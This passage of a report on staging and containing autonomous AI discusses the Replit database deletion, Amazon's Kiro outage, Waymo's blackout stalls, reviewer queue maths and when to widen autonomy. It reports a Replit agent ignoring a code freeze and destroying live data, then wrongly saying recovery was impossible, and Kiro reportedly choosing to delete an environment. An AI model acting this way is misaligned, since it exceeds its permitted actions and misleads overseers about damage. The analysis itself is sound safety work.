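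Lemkin had been building an application with the agent for nine days. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce it. The application also used one database for both development and live data. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

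The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reports. Anyone who relies on an agent's account of the damage may therefore give up on recoverable data or miss damage that the agent hasn't mentioned. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and the missing separation explains the outcome well enough.

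Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The most useful fix that followed was separating development data from live data, because this works even if the agent ignores every instruction. According to Replit's current documentation, later changes in development don't directly modify live data. The planning-only mode is weaker because, as SaaStr points out, it doesn't enforce a freeze when the agent is in its normal mode.

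A gateway like Google's would have given several more chances to stop the deletion. There was no open incident to justify it, and a dry run could have shown that it would remove every record.

### The AWS interruption and Amazon's account of it

The second case is disputed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody had required a second person's approval.

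Amazon agrees there was an interruption but blames a person who had been given the wrong access, not AI. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Its public statement omits how long the interruption lasted and what Kiro did.

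The accounts also differ over an earlier incident. The Financial Times reported that another Amazon AI tool had caused a disruption some months before. Amazon told the newspaper it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems, but Amazon hasn't explained it.

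The distinction between user error and AI error in the December event matters less than the dispute suggests, because both sides describe access that was too broad. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The company is right that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage, but that is a reason to give an agent narrower access than its user, as Google does with separate identities and temporary permissions. The rule against deletion in AWS's newer DevOps Agent would have blocked the action that the Financial Times describes, although Kiro is a different product.

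A later incident shows that leaving the action to a person isn't enough either. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026. Amazon says that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

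According to Amazon, this failure occurred at the equivalent of L1, where the software only advises. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. Limits on the action itself would have helped, whether an engineer or the software proposed it.

### When changes arrive too fast for canaries and rollback

Google expects AI to multiply the number of changes engineers must release safely. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe organisations that want their programmers to produce up to four times as much. If each change is as likely to contain a fault as before, four times as many changes will cause four times as many incidents. This is Google's main argument for autonomous repair, since it wants to keep the cost of operations steady.

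Engineers won't be able to review code line by line as fast as AI writes it, and the paper warns that trying leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. Google wants engineers to review the design, the purpose and the safety rules before AI writes the code. A second agent, isolated from the one that wrote the code, would then define the tests. Isolation keeps the second agent from copying the first one's assumptions, but if both use the same model, they may still overlook the same fault.

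Canary releases become a bottleneck too. If each change spends an hour in a canary and engineers test changes one after another, 10 changes a day take 10 hours, but 40 would take 40 hours. Testing the 40 in groups of four takes 10 hours. However, if each change has a 2% chance of a fault, a group of four has about an 8% chance of containing one, and when a fault appears, engineers have to find out which change caused it.

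Google's answer is "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", in which automated checks assess the health of a release quickly enough to replace fixed waiting times. The paper gives few details. This should work well for frequent, visible errors in busy services. But some changes will still need a long canary, such as those that might make a program slowly use up its machine's memory and crash after six hours. Engineers will have to decide which changes need one.

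Rollback has a different problem, because it can remove useful changes along with the faulty one. If engineers discover a fault after 30 further changes have gone live, returning to the last good version would remove all 30, perhaps including a repair for a security hole. Google calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the requests that programmers make to add their changes to the shared code.

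One proposed solution is to use *feature flags*, switches that turn off a single piece of code while the rest keeps running. They are fast and precise, provided that programmers put a switch around the faulty code beforehand. But switching one off everywhere at once is an unstaged change, and CrowdStrike's configuration file caused so much damage because it was released that way. Flags also create more combinations that engineers might need to test, since 20 independent on/off switches have more than a million possible settings.

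The other solution is to "fix forward", where AI writes and releases a small correction and leaves the later changes in place. This avoids reopening the security hole, but the correction is new code, written in a hurry, that has never run on the live service, whereas a rollback returns to a version that has worked before. Google reports no results for fixing forward. A cautious operator would turn off the faulty feature first, then give the correction its own canary release.

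## When many contained systems fail together

A canary release protects the customers of the operator that runs it, but systems that are well contained individually can still fail together. They may share a supplier or act on each other's output. Each may do harm too small for its own operator to notice. Or one event may trigger human review of all of them at once.

### One supplier, many customers

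CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to every customer at once, and the failure was obvious because computers crashed. If an AI supplier gave all its customers a new model version that misread "twice weekly" as "twice daily" slightly more often than the old one, their computers would keep working, so the errors would be harder to notice.

A supplier can also loosen containment for many customers at once. Microsoft let its repair agent act alone by default, so the customers who accept that setting all lack the same intervention point. Each customer can judge whether that is safe for its own services, but not what happens if thousands of others make the same choice.

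### Agents that act on each other's output

Suppose a wholesaler's agent misreads a delivery note and lists a drug as out of stock. The agents of forty pharmacies order from a second wholesaler instead, each within its own spending limit. The second wholesaler's stock falls and its agent raises the price. Other pharmacies' agents treat the increase as a sign of shortage and order early. Every agent has kept to its rules, and no pharmacy's logs contain the original mistake.

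Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, sort such systems by how much governance any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who governs | Failures that arise there | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Misread handovers, spreading errors, false agreement | The organisation, over the whole system |
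| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Conflicting incentives, agents that others can't inspect | Each organisation over its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Agents nobody can verify, harmful behaviour by whole populations of agents | Each organisation over its own agents, plus voluntary collective action |

The failures accumulate, so an open system can have all of them. In one of the framework's examples from a single organisation, a chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip but doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a compulsory airport field would have made the booking agent stop and ask. A single organisation can require that form because it controls both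 agents. Two companies would have to agree on it, and an agent on the open internet may belong to someone who hasn't agreed to use it.

Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. A second company's agent may therefore confirm a mistake instead of catching it.

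When nobody governs the whole system, an organisation can narrow its own agent's job, for instance by letting it settle delivery dates but not prices. It can contain and verify every exchange with an outside agent. It can also join others in adopting voluntary standards and building shared services, such as registries that identify agents. But it can't stop an outside agent or reverse what that agent has done, so it has to put most of its protection at its own boundary.

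Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry suggest that, in mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents on purpose, and most of the failures between companies are still predictions. But a company may be in the open tier without realising it, because a chatbot designed for human customers becomes part of a larger system of agents as soon as one customer sends an agent to talk to it.

### Harms too small for one operator to see

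A hundred clinics use the same AI system, and each renews 1,000 prescriptions a month with it. Normally 1% of renewals cause some minor harm, or 10 per clinic. A new version raises the rate to 1.5%. Each clinic now sees about 15 cases, which could easily be chance, as in the small canary release described earlier. The total across all clinics rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Chance normally moves that total by only about 32, so the increase is clear to anyone who adds up the figures. If nobody does, an extra 500 patients are harmed every month and no clinic's alarm goes off.

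Lipskiy and Flowerday propose treating widely used healthcare AI as critical infrastructure and preparing for its failures much as health authorities prepare for outbreaks. They liken AI failures to epidemics only in that both can stay hidden, spread across institutions and exceed any one institution's authority. Reporting channels therefore have to exist before anything goes wrong, they argue.

Their framework begins with stronger checks before deployment. After deployment, hospitals would share three sources of information: routine performance figures, reports such as clinicians' concerns and suppliers' notices, and detailed case reviews by a few well-staffed "sentinel" hospitals. Crossing an agreed threshold would trigger an investigation and, if necessary, a rollback and repair, and the lessons would be passed to every other site.

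The two cases behind the proposal call for different kinds of surveillance. The sepsis predictor was a single product that performed poorly and produced a heavy burden of alerts, and pooling results across hospitals could have revealed this. The software for finding pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise features of particular hospitals as well as signs of the disease. Its accuracy varied between hospitals, so a pooled average could have hidden the fault, with good results at one offsetting bad results at another. A surveillance system would need to compare results between hospitals as well as pool them.

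Lipskiy and Flowerday also note that other safety-critical industries match the checks on a component to the damage its failure could do. Healthcare AI has no widely accepted scale for this, so a predictor running in hundreds of hospitals may get less systematic scrutiny than a minor part of an industrial control system. This is a good reason to grade clinical AI by how widely it is used. The rest of the framework is untested, and it depends on hospitals reporting their own errors, which they may be reluctant to do if neighbouring hospitals don't report theirs.

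### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

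Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that some lights failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary, but it probably counted stops as cars.

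Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of them, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. It is sensible for a single car to wait for advice at a dark junction, but it becomes a problem when hundreds do so on the same streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

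*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. The hotline the city used to get cars moved therefore failed at the same time as the cars' own system for getting help, and for the same reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

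### How a reviewer queue collapses

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven autonomous vehicle companies a senator questioned disclosed how often remote assistants step in. The following numbers are therefore invented.

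A fleet has 1,000 cars and ten reviewers, who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute, and about 96% of requests find a reviewer free. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car asks ten times as often, or once every ten minutes. In the first minute the cars send 100 requests, and the reviewers can answer only 20 of them.

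The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting sends no further requests. It settles when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the reviewers can answer:

**cars stopped = fleet − (answers per minute ÷ requests per moving car per minute)**

That gives 1,000 − (20 ÷ 0.1), or 800 cars standing still at any moment. About 500 of them stop within the first ten minutes.

| Situation | Reviewers | Cars stopped at any moment | Time until a car gets its answer |
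|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 5 | About 30 seconds |
| Requests triple | 10 | 333 | 17 minutes |
| Requests rise tenfold | 10 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Tenfold, twice the staff | 20 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Tenfold, five times the staff | 50 | About 50 | Under a minute |

A team that is busy only half the time on a normal day can't keep up with even a threefold surge in requests. The earlier reviewer calculation assumed a steady workload, which is reasonable for random errors but not for a power cut. Hiring the 50 reviewers needed for the worst day is expensive, because they would be busy only 10% of the time on other days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car sent a fifth as many during an outage, the original ten reviewers could just about keep up.

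Waymo has chosen to reduce the requests by marking areas with a blackout, which gives its cars more context. An internal alert also now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The alert is a clear improvement, since pausing earlier would have left fewer cars on the streets. The drawback of fewer requests is that if the software misjudges one kind of dark junction, every car in the fleet will misjudge it while fewer people are checking. Waymo's filing doesn't report how often cars make mistakes when they cross without confirmation.

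### What the regulators did

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry paying passengers, questioned Waymo in January 2026. The company at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed its figures voluntarily, but argued that the outage raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules. San Francisco, by contrast, asked for compulsory emergency plans that would be tested in exercises with city agencies and grow with the fleet, because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases".

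In May, the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but staff considered the objection outside their remit because another agency oversees road safety. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that commissioners can vote on from 8 October, covers airports, exemptions and permits but has no section on outages.

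The other agency, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), adopted stricter rules in April. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) doesn't mention the outage, but several of the rules are relevant to it. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet.

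The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The two-minute rule is limited because a car hemmed in by other stopped cars can't leave, even if its operator tells it to. The DMV's announcement also describes licensing and training standards for remote staff, but it doesn't mention any test of whether a company has enough of them for a surge.

### Measures above a single operator

No single operator can fix these problems, so some measures have to come from suppliers, regulators or groups of operators. Each would have to show something specific before anyone relied on it:

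| Measure | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Staggered supplier updates | A fault becomes visible at the first sites before the next ones receive it |
| Shared incident reports | Pooled reports reveal a fault sooner than any operator's own records |
| Second supplier or manual fallback | It doesn't share the fault, and it can carry the whole load |
| Limits on simultaneous use | Reviewers can cope with a surge from every permitted system at once |
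| A halt across operators | Stopping is safer than continuing, and the systems can stop somewhere safe |

**Staggered updates** apply a staged rollout across all of a supplier's customers. If a fault takes two weeks to notice, a supplier that updates five of a hundred hospitals and waits two weeks before updating the rest exposes only those five to the fault. The other 95 get every improvement late, so urgent security fixes need a faster route. The first group should include hospitals of different sizes with different kinds of patients, and the same hospitals shouldn't always go first. A regulator could check this from a list of which version ran where and when.

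Shared reports need to include the software version and the total number of cases, because 15 errors in 1,000 renewals is 100 times the error rate of 15 in 100,000. The organisers could test the system by adding a simulated fault to the reports from several sites and timing how long someone takes to notice. Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing. SFMTA complains that San Francisco still can't see where Waymo's cars stopped or for how long, although the city has to plan for the next outage.

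**A second supplier** offers less protection if both suppliers build on the same model, and Kim and colleagues' 60% figure suggests that even different models share many mistakes. The backup can also fail from overload if every customer switches to it on the same day. A manual fallback avoids relying on a shared model. Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars, which have a human driver and driver-assistance software, completed all their rides during the power cut. Tesla is Waymo's rival, but its claim is plausible because a person at the wheel doesn't need to wait for a remote answer. However, people need practice to take over, and the fallback mustn't depend on whatever has failed. The power cut, for example, hit Waymo's own facilities as well as the traffic lights.

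**Limits on simultaneous use** follow from the queue calculation. The ten reviewers could serve about 200 cars in a tenfold surge, so a regulator might cap the fleet in any one area at 200. An operator that wanted 1,000 would first have to show that it had more reviewers, fewer requests, or a reliable way to clear the road.

### What trading halts suggest

Stock markets have decades of experience with stopping many independent parties at once. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts. Under the current rules, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

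Trading halts are meant to give people time to check whether a fall in price reflects real news. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract was enough for its price to stop falling and start recovering. But the pause covered only that contract, and many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a penny.

The argument against trading halts is that people who expect one may rush to sell before it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5% market move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days. The second time, it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the rule that night. In a theoretical model that Chen, Petukhov and colleagues published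 in 2024, such a halt makes prices more volatile and so is more likely to be triggered.

The American trading halts of March 2020 are the best recent test. Trading stopped on four days, and a working group of exchanges and brokers concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. But its members were judging their own rules, and on three of the four days the index closed down more than the 7% that triggers a halt. Nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halts. On balance, the evidence favours halts that cover all the linked markets and have limits far enough apart that reaching one doesn't start a race to the next.

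Halting AI systems can also leave cars blocking the road and patients without medicine, a problem that mostly doesn't arise when markets halt trading. San Francisco received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to get off the streets. A halt across several operators would therefore have to specify what each system does next, such as where a car parks or who renews a prescription that runs out that night. The DMV's emergency zones are an early version of such a halt for cars, because one local official can clear an area of every company's vehicles.

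### Why more models can mean more risk

If shared models cause joint failures, requiring hospitals or companies to use different ones could reduce that risk, but every model has to be checked, and expert reviewers and test cases are limited. If one model makes no serious errors in 3,000 reviewed cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its serious error rate. Dividing the same cases among five models leaves 600 for each and raises the bound for each to 0.5%. Five models are less likely to fail together, but there is more uncertainty about how often each one fails. Staff also have to learn each model's weaknesses, and each model's updates need testing.

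Which risk matters more depends on what a joint failure would do. If an AI system drafts appointment letters, a bad day at each of a hundred hospitals does about the same harm whether the failures happen together or separately, so one thoroughly tested model is the better choice. Avoiding a joint failure matters more when simultaneous failures would do more harm than separate ones, as in the hundred-hospitals example.

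A compromise in such situations is to give the main model 80% of the work and a backup 20%. Out of 3,000 reviewed cases, the main model would get 2,400, which would raise its upper bound only from 0.1% to 0.125%. The backup's bound would still be 0.5%, but staff would know how to use the backup, and it would have a record on real cases before everyone needed it.

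## What containment costs and when to grant full autonomy

A backup model takes money and reviewers' time even in years when the main model never fails. Every other safeguard has drawbacks too, and some may affect patients or customers without their knowing, because a system in a small trial can't help anyone outside it.

### What people lose while a system is confined

Containment delays deployment, requires reviewers' labour, limits the work the system can do, and makes people miss benefits while they wait. The labour is the easiest to measure. WellSpan Health, a group of nine hospitals, has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. A person reviews every interaction before the system gets more autonomy, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. If each review took three minutes, a month's calls would take 7,000 hours, which is full-time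 work for about 44 people.

Missed benefits are harder to estimate. Managed Healthcare Executive cites a federal figure of more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs when patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only part of that, since people also stop taking drugs because of price or side effects. The benefit lost to staging in Utah is smaller still, because patients in the first phase already get their renewals and only have to wait for a doctor to approve them.

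About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them to later phases. Putting safety first was reasonable, but it means nobody can say what patients lose from a month of delay. The office could have started counting the days patients go without their medicine at the first renewal.

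Interviews with developers give the clearest evidence of the work a confined system can't do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents and have experience reducing their products' risks.

| What developers described | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixing some of the agent's actions or responses in advance | 15 |
| Limiting its tools or how it uses them | 8 |
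| Limiting its autonomy, for example by requiring approval | 7 |
| Giving it narrower or easier goals | 5 |
| Cost: more engineering work | 22 |
| Cost: worse performance or a less useful agent | 12 |
| Cost: competition with other business priorities | 10 |
| Cost: time pressure | 9 |
| Cost: more computing time and money | 6 |

One developer's team built an agent to handle requests that a keyword search couldn't, then turned it into a predefined workflow. The agent became more predictable but lost some of the flexibility it was built for. Another developer said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less valuable the agent becomes. But checks can save time. A third developer added them partway through long tasks so that users didn't wait an hour to find out that the agent had gone wrong.

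Each count includes only the developers who raised that point in conversation, so the other 28 may also limit their agents' autonomy. The costs apply to safety measures in general, not only to limits on what an agent may do. Lee and colleagues caution that a sample from one company doesn't represent the industry.

### How far companies confine their agents

A larger survey suggests that most companies keep their agents to narrow work. In *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 decision makers at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Sixty percent said their most advanced agent did what the report calls "simple, rules-based tasks". Only 16% had an agent that worked across the whole company, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

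The 60% combines two answers. In 29% of companies, the most advanced agent carries out one task, such as sending a reminder. In another 31%, it handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval, which isn't obviously simple. The question was also about what the agent could do, not what the company had forbidden, so some of these agents may be limited by poor ability rather than by confinement. In the same survey, 28% of companies reported no measurable value from agents yet, which would be reason enough not to expand them.

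The authors work for HFS Research, an advisory firm that carried out the survey "in partnership with" the IT-services company Infosys. In its announcement, Infosys calls it a joint report, doesn't say who paid for it, and promotes its own AI services beside the findings. Both firms earn money from companies that want to do more with AI. That is a reason to be wary of the report's conclusion that the remedy is to redesign the company around agents, though it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

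### When staging is worth its cost

Suppose a tool in full use would prevent 10 serious events a month, such as hospital admissions of people who have run out of medicine. Its developers could release it to everyone now or expand it gradually over six months. With a gradual release, half the patients would have the tool on average during those six months, so it would prevent 30 fewer events than a full release.

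The tool may also have a serious fault that testing missed. At full release, such a fault would cause 500 events before anyone stopped it. Under staging it would cause 25. Staging therefore costs 30 events whether or not the fault exists, and saves 475 if it does:

**break-even chance = events lost to staging ÷ (fault's harm at full release − fault's harm under staging)**

That gives 30 ÷ 475, or about 6.3%. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, staging prevents 47.5 events on average and adds 30. If the chance is 2%, it prevents only 9.5, so immediate release is better.

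| What changes | Events lost to staging | Fault's harm at full release | Fault's harm under staging | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 500 | 25 | 6.3% |
| Operators can undo half the harm | 30 | 250 | 12.5 | 12.6% |
| Monitoring stops the fault in a tenth of the time | 30 | 50 | 2.5 | 63% |
| The worst case is ten times as bad | 30 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.63% |
| Patients who wait get a supervised version that prevents 8 of the 10 events | 6 | 500 | 25 | 1.3% |
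| The fault appears only after staging ends | 30 | 500 | 500 | Staging never pays |

A short trial can be enough for an agent that restarts programs, because engineers see a failed restart within minutes and can usually fix it. Slower detection normally strengthens the case for staging, but not when problems take longer to appear than the trial lasts. In medicine, a six-month trial will miss a side effect that takes a year to develop, so making patients wait for the trial to end doesn't protect them from it. Following patients for longer would help more than delaying the release.

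The supervised version provides most of the benefit while people wait for full autonomy, which greatly reduces what is lost by waiting. Google's tools that only advise engineers already shorten outages, for example, so an autonomous version should get credit only for the further improvement. Comparing it with having no tool at all overstates the loss from each month of supervision.

The team can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop a trial. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a fault at 10%, and the trial would reveal 80% of such faults. If none appears, the chance that one remains falls to about 2.2%. Delaying for the equivalent of another month would lead to 10 more events, so it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 2.1% chance (10 ÷ 475) of revealing a fault, which means it would have to reveal nearly every remaining fault.

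### When nobody knows the chance of a fault

The method's weak point is that the chance of a serious fault in a new version is hard to estimate. A developer could use its past releases, but few developers have enough of them. If 3 of its last 40 versions had a serious fault, the best estimate is 7.5%, which favours staging. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%, and at the low end staging does more harm than good. The record may also be irrelevant if the new version can do things that the old ones couldn't.

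People may disagree about the worst case by more than a factor of ten, particularly for a system that hundreds of hospitals share, and the calculation is then more useful in reverse. Anyone who wants to immediately release the tool in the first row has to believe that the chance of a serious fault is below 6.3%. Their colleagues can ask what evidence supports that belief, which is easier to discuss than whether the tool is "safe".

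Adding up events also leaves out who is harmed. The 30 people harmed by waiting may mostly be patients without a regular doctor, while a fault could harm people who already had good care. Deciding how to divide the risk between these groups takes more than a total.

### The argument that delay harms patients too

If an AI system renews the wrong drug and the patient has a stroke, somebody may file an incident report, but probably nobody will file one for a patient who has a stroke because a cautious trial kept her from renewing her blood-pressure pills. A regulator who looks only at incident reports will therefore always find a reason to delay giving the system more autonomy.

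Utah's officials make this case mainly on the grounds of access to care. Margaret Busse, head of the state's commerce department, told reporters that AI could lower costs and make better use of scarce staff, according to FOX 13. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035. Michelle Mello, who has criticised parts of the trial, accepts in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor for a renewal.

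Others object that people hold AI to a standard they don't apply elsewhere. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, tracks 260 AI tools on a dashboard. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, says the dashboard also shows how many people died in North American hospital car parks last year, which was 120. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) quotes a similar comparison by Bob Wachter, who doubts that a certified AI tool would be any riskier than the cursory online consultations in which patients already get prescriptions for obesity or hair loss from doctors they have never met.

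The car-park figure shows that hospitals tolerate other risks, but not that AI is less dangerous, because there is no comparable count of deaths from AI. Those deaths are harder to identify than deaths in a garage, since a death after a missed warning can look like the natural course of a disease. Faults in AI also spread, unlike accidents in garages, and John Whyte of the American Medical Association argues in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. Wachter's comparison also depends on the tool having passed a rigorous assessment, and staging is one way to provide it.

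CommonSpirit is also more cautious in practice than its dashboard suggests. Barchi says a clinician will always stand between an AI tool and a patient when the tool diagnoses or acts. He wants hospitals to use more AI without removing the doctor. The argument that delay does harm is a good reason to keep trials short and to measure that harm, but it doesn't justify skipping trials.

### Whether some decisions should always stay with a person

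Most objections to autonomous prescribing are about errors, so better results could in principle answer them. Whyte's objection in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) goes beyond errors. He describes medical decisions as a fundamental part of the doctor-patient relationship and worries about a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic tests.

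On this view, a patient is owed more than a correct answer. A doctor can explain a decision, reconsider it when the patient objects, and lose their licence for making it carelessly. Software can produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it to account. This matters most for decisions that override somebody's wishes or depend on what they value, such as detaining a psychiatric patient or ending life support. A low error rate offers little reassurance in these cases, because people may disagree about what counts as an error.

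A person's signature provides none of this if the person doesn't really decide. A patient can't reason with a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals without reading them. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, keeping a person "whatever the error rate" also means more injuries, and anyone who defends the rule should say how many they would accept. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' economic fears, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Doctors and the companies both have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show who is right.

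The case for always requiring a human to decide is convincing when the state or a hospital acts against someone's will, but weak when a patient wants another 90 days of the same cholesterol pill and would rather not pay for an appointment. Utah hasn't yet settled which decisions will always need a human. Busse said the state will "always want to have a human involved somewhere", which could mean a doctor who approves each prescription or an official who reads a monthly report.

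### Whether staging only makes a decision look careful

Some of the Utah licensing board's complaints suggest another worry, that a carefully staged trial can lend legitimacy to a release officials have already decided on. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told reporters that officials had in effect told members "you don't have a say in it". KSL reports that in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, though it had not yet published any peer-reviewed study of them. The state's AI office says it wants its pilots to have a workable way to expand. If they expand whatever the results, the monthly reports and phases mainly reassure the public.

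The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board that the state can modify or cancel the trial, and that the system must show consistent safety before it advances. There is some evidence for this, since the state has removed drugs from the list and kept doctors approving every renewal for longer than the company seems to have expected. Staging also limits harm even if officials are determined to expand the trial, as long as they would still stop after a serious fault.

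A better test is whether anyone can name a result that would end the trial. FOX 13 reports that under Utah's new arrangements, outside evaluators will identify the evidence that could change a decision to approve or reject a product, although the state keeps the final say. A committee's approvals are also more credible if it has refused some proposals, as CommonSpirit's governance committee has done with 17 proposed uses of AI.

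### When to widen, hold or withdraw autonomy

Full autonomy here means that nobody approves individual actions. Monitoring, later review of a sample and the emergency stop all continue. Beyond a well-written gate for the next stage, five conditions should decide how much autonomy a system has:

| Condition | Widen | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for this task | Enough cases without a serious error, including the riskiest ones | The good results come from other tasks | A serious error occurs |
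| Reversible effects | Operators have undone the action in practice | Nobody has tried to undo it | An attempt to undo it fails |
| A working stop | A recent drill stopped everything in time | The model, tools or permissions have changed since the drill | A stop order fails |
| Capacity to review | Reviewers can handle a surge and still catch planted errors | The queue is growing | Reviewers approve cases without reading them |
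| A named person answerable | One person answers for the results and can stop the system | Several teams share the role | That person leaves and nobody takes over |

Operators should widen a system's autonomy only when it meets all five conditions, and a single failure is enough reason to withdraw that autonomy. They should decide this one task at a time, as Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai suggests in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026). He says some actions can run directly, others need confirmation, and some "should never be available to the model at all". An irreversible action fails the second condition, so a person should keep approving it unless waiting for approval would do more harm.

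Companies may find the last condition the hardest. In the survey by Daher and colleagues, 28% of companies described accountability for agents as fragmented or competing, and another 20% were still debating who owned it. At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers said they had limited ownership of some risks, often because another team had built the component. One called regulatory concerns "not really my concern". The person who answers for the results also needs the power to stop the system, because otherwise they would be blamed for failures they had no authority to stop.

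Withdrawing autonomy is hard because people have to take the work back. If a clinic returns to having doctors check 2,000 prescription renewals a day at three minutes each, it needs 100 hours of their time a day, or about 13 doctors. A clinic that has let those doctors go can only suspend the system, which leaves its patients with nowhere to renew their prescriptions. Before expanding the system's autonomy, a clinic should therefore decide who would take over the checks.

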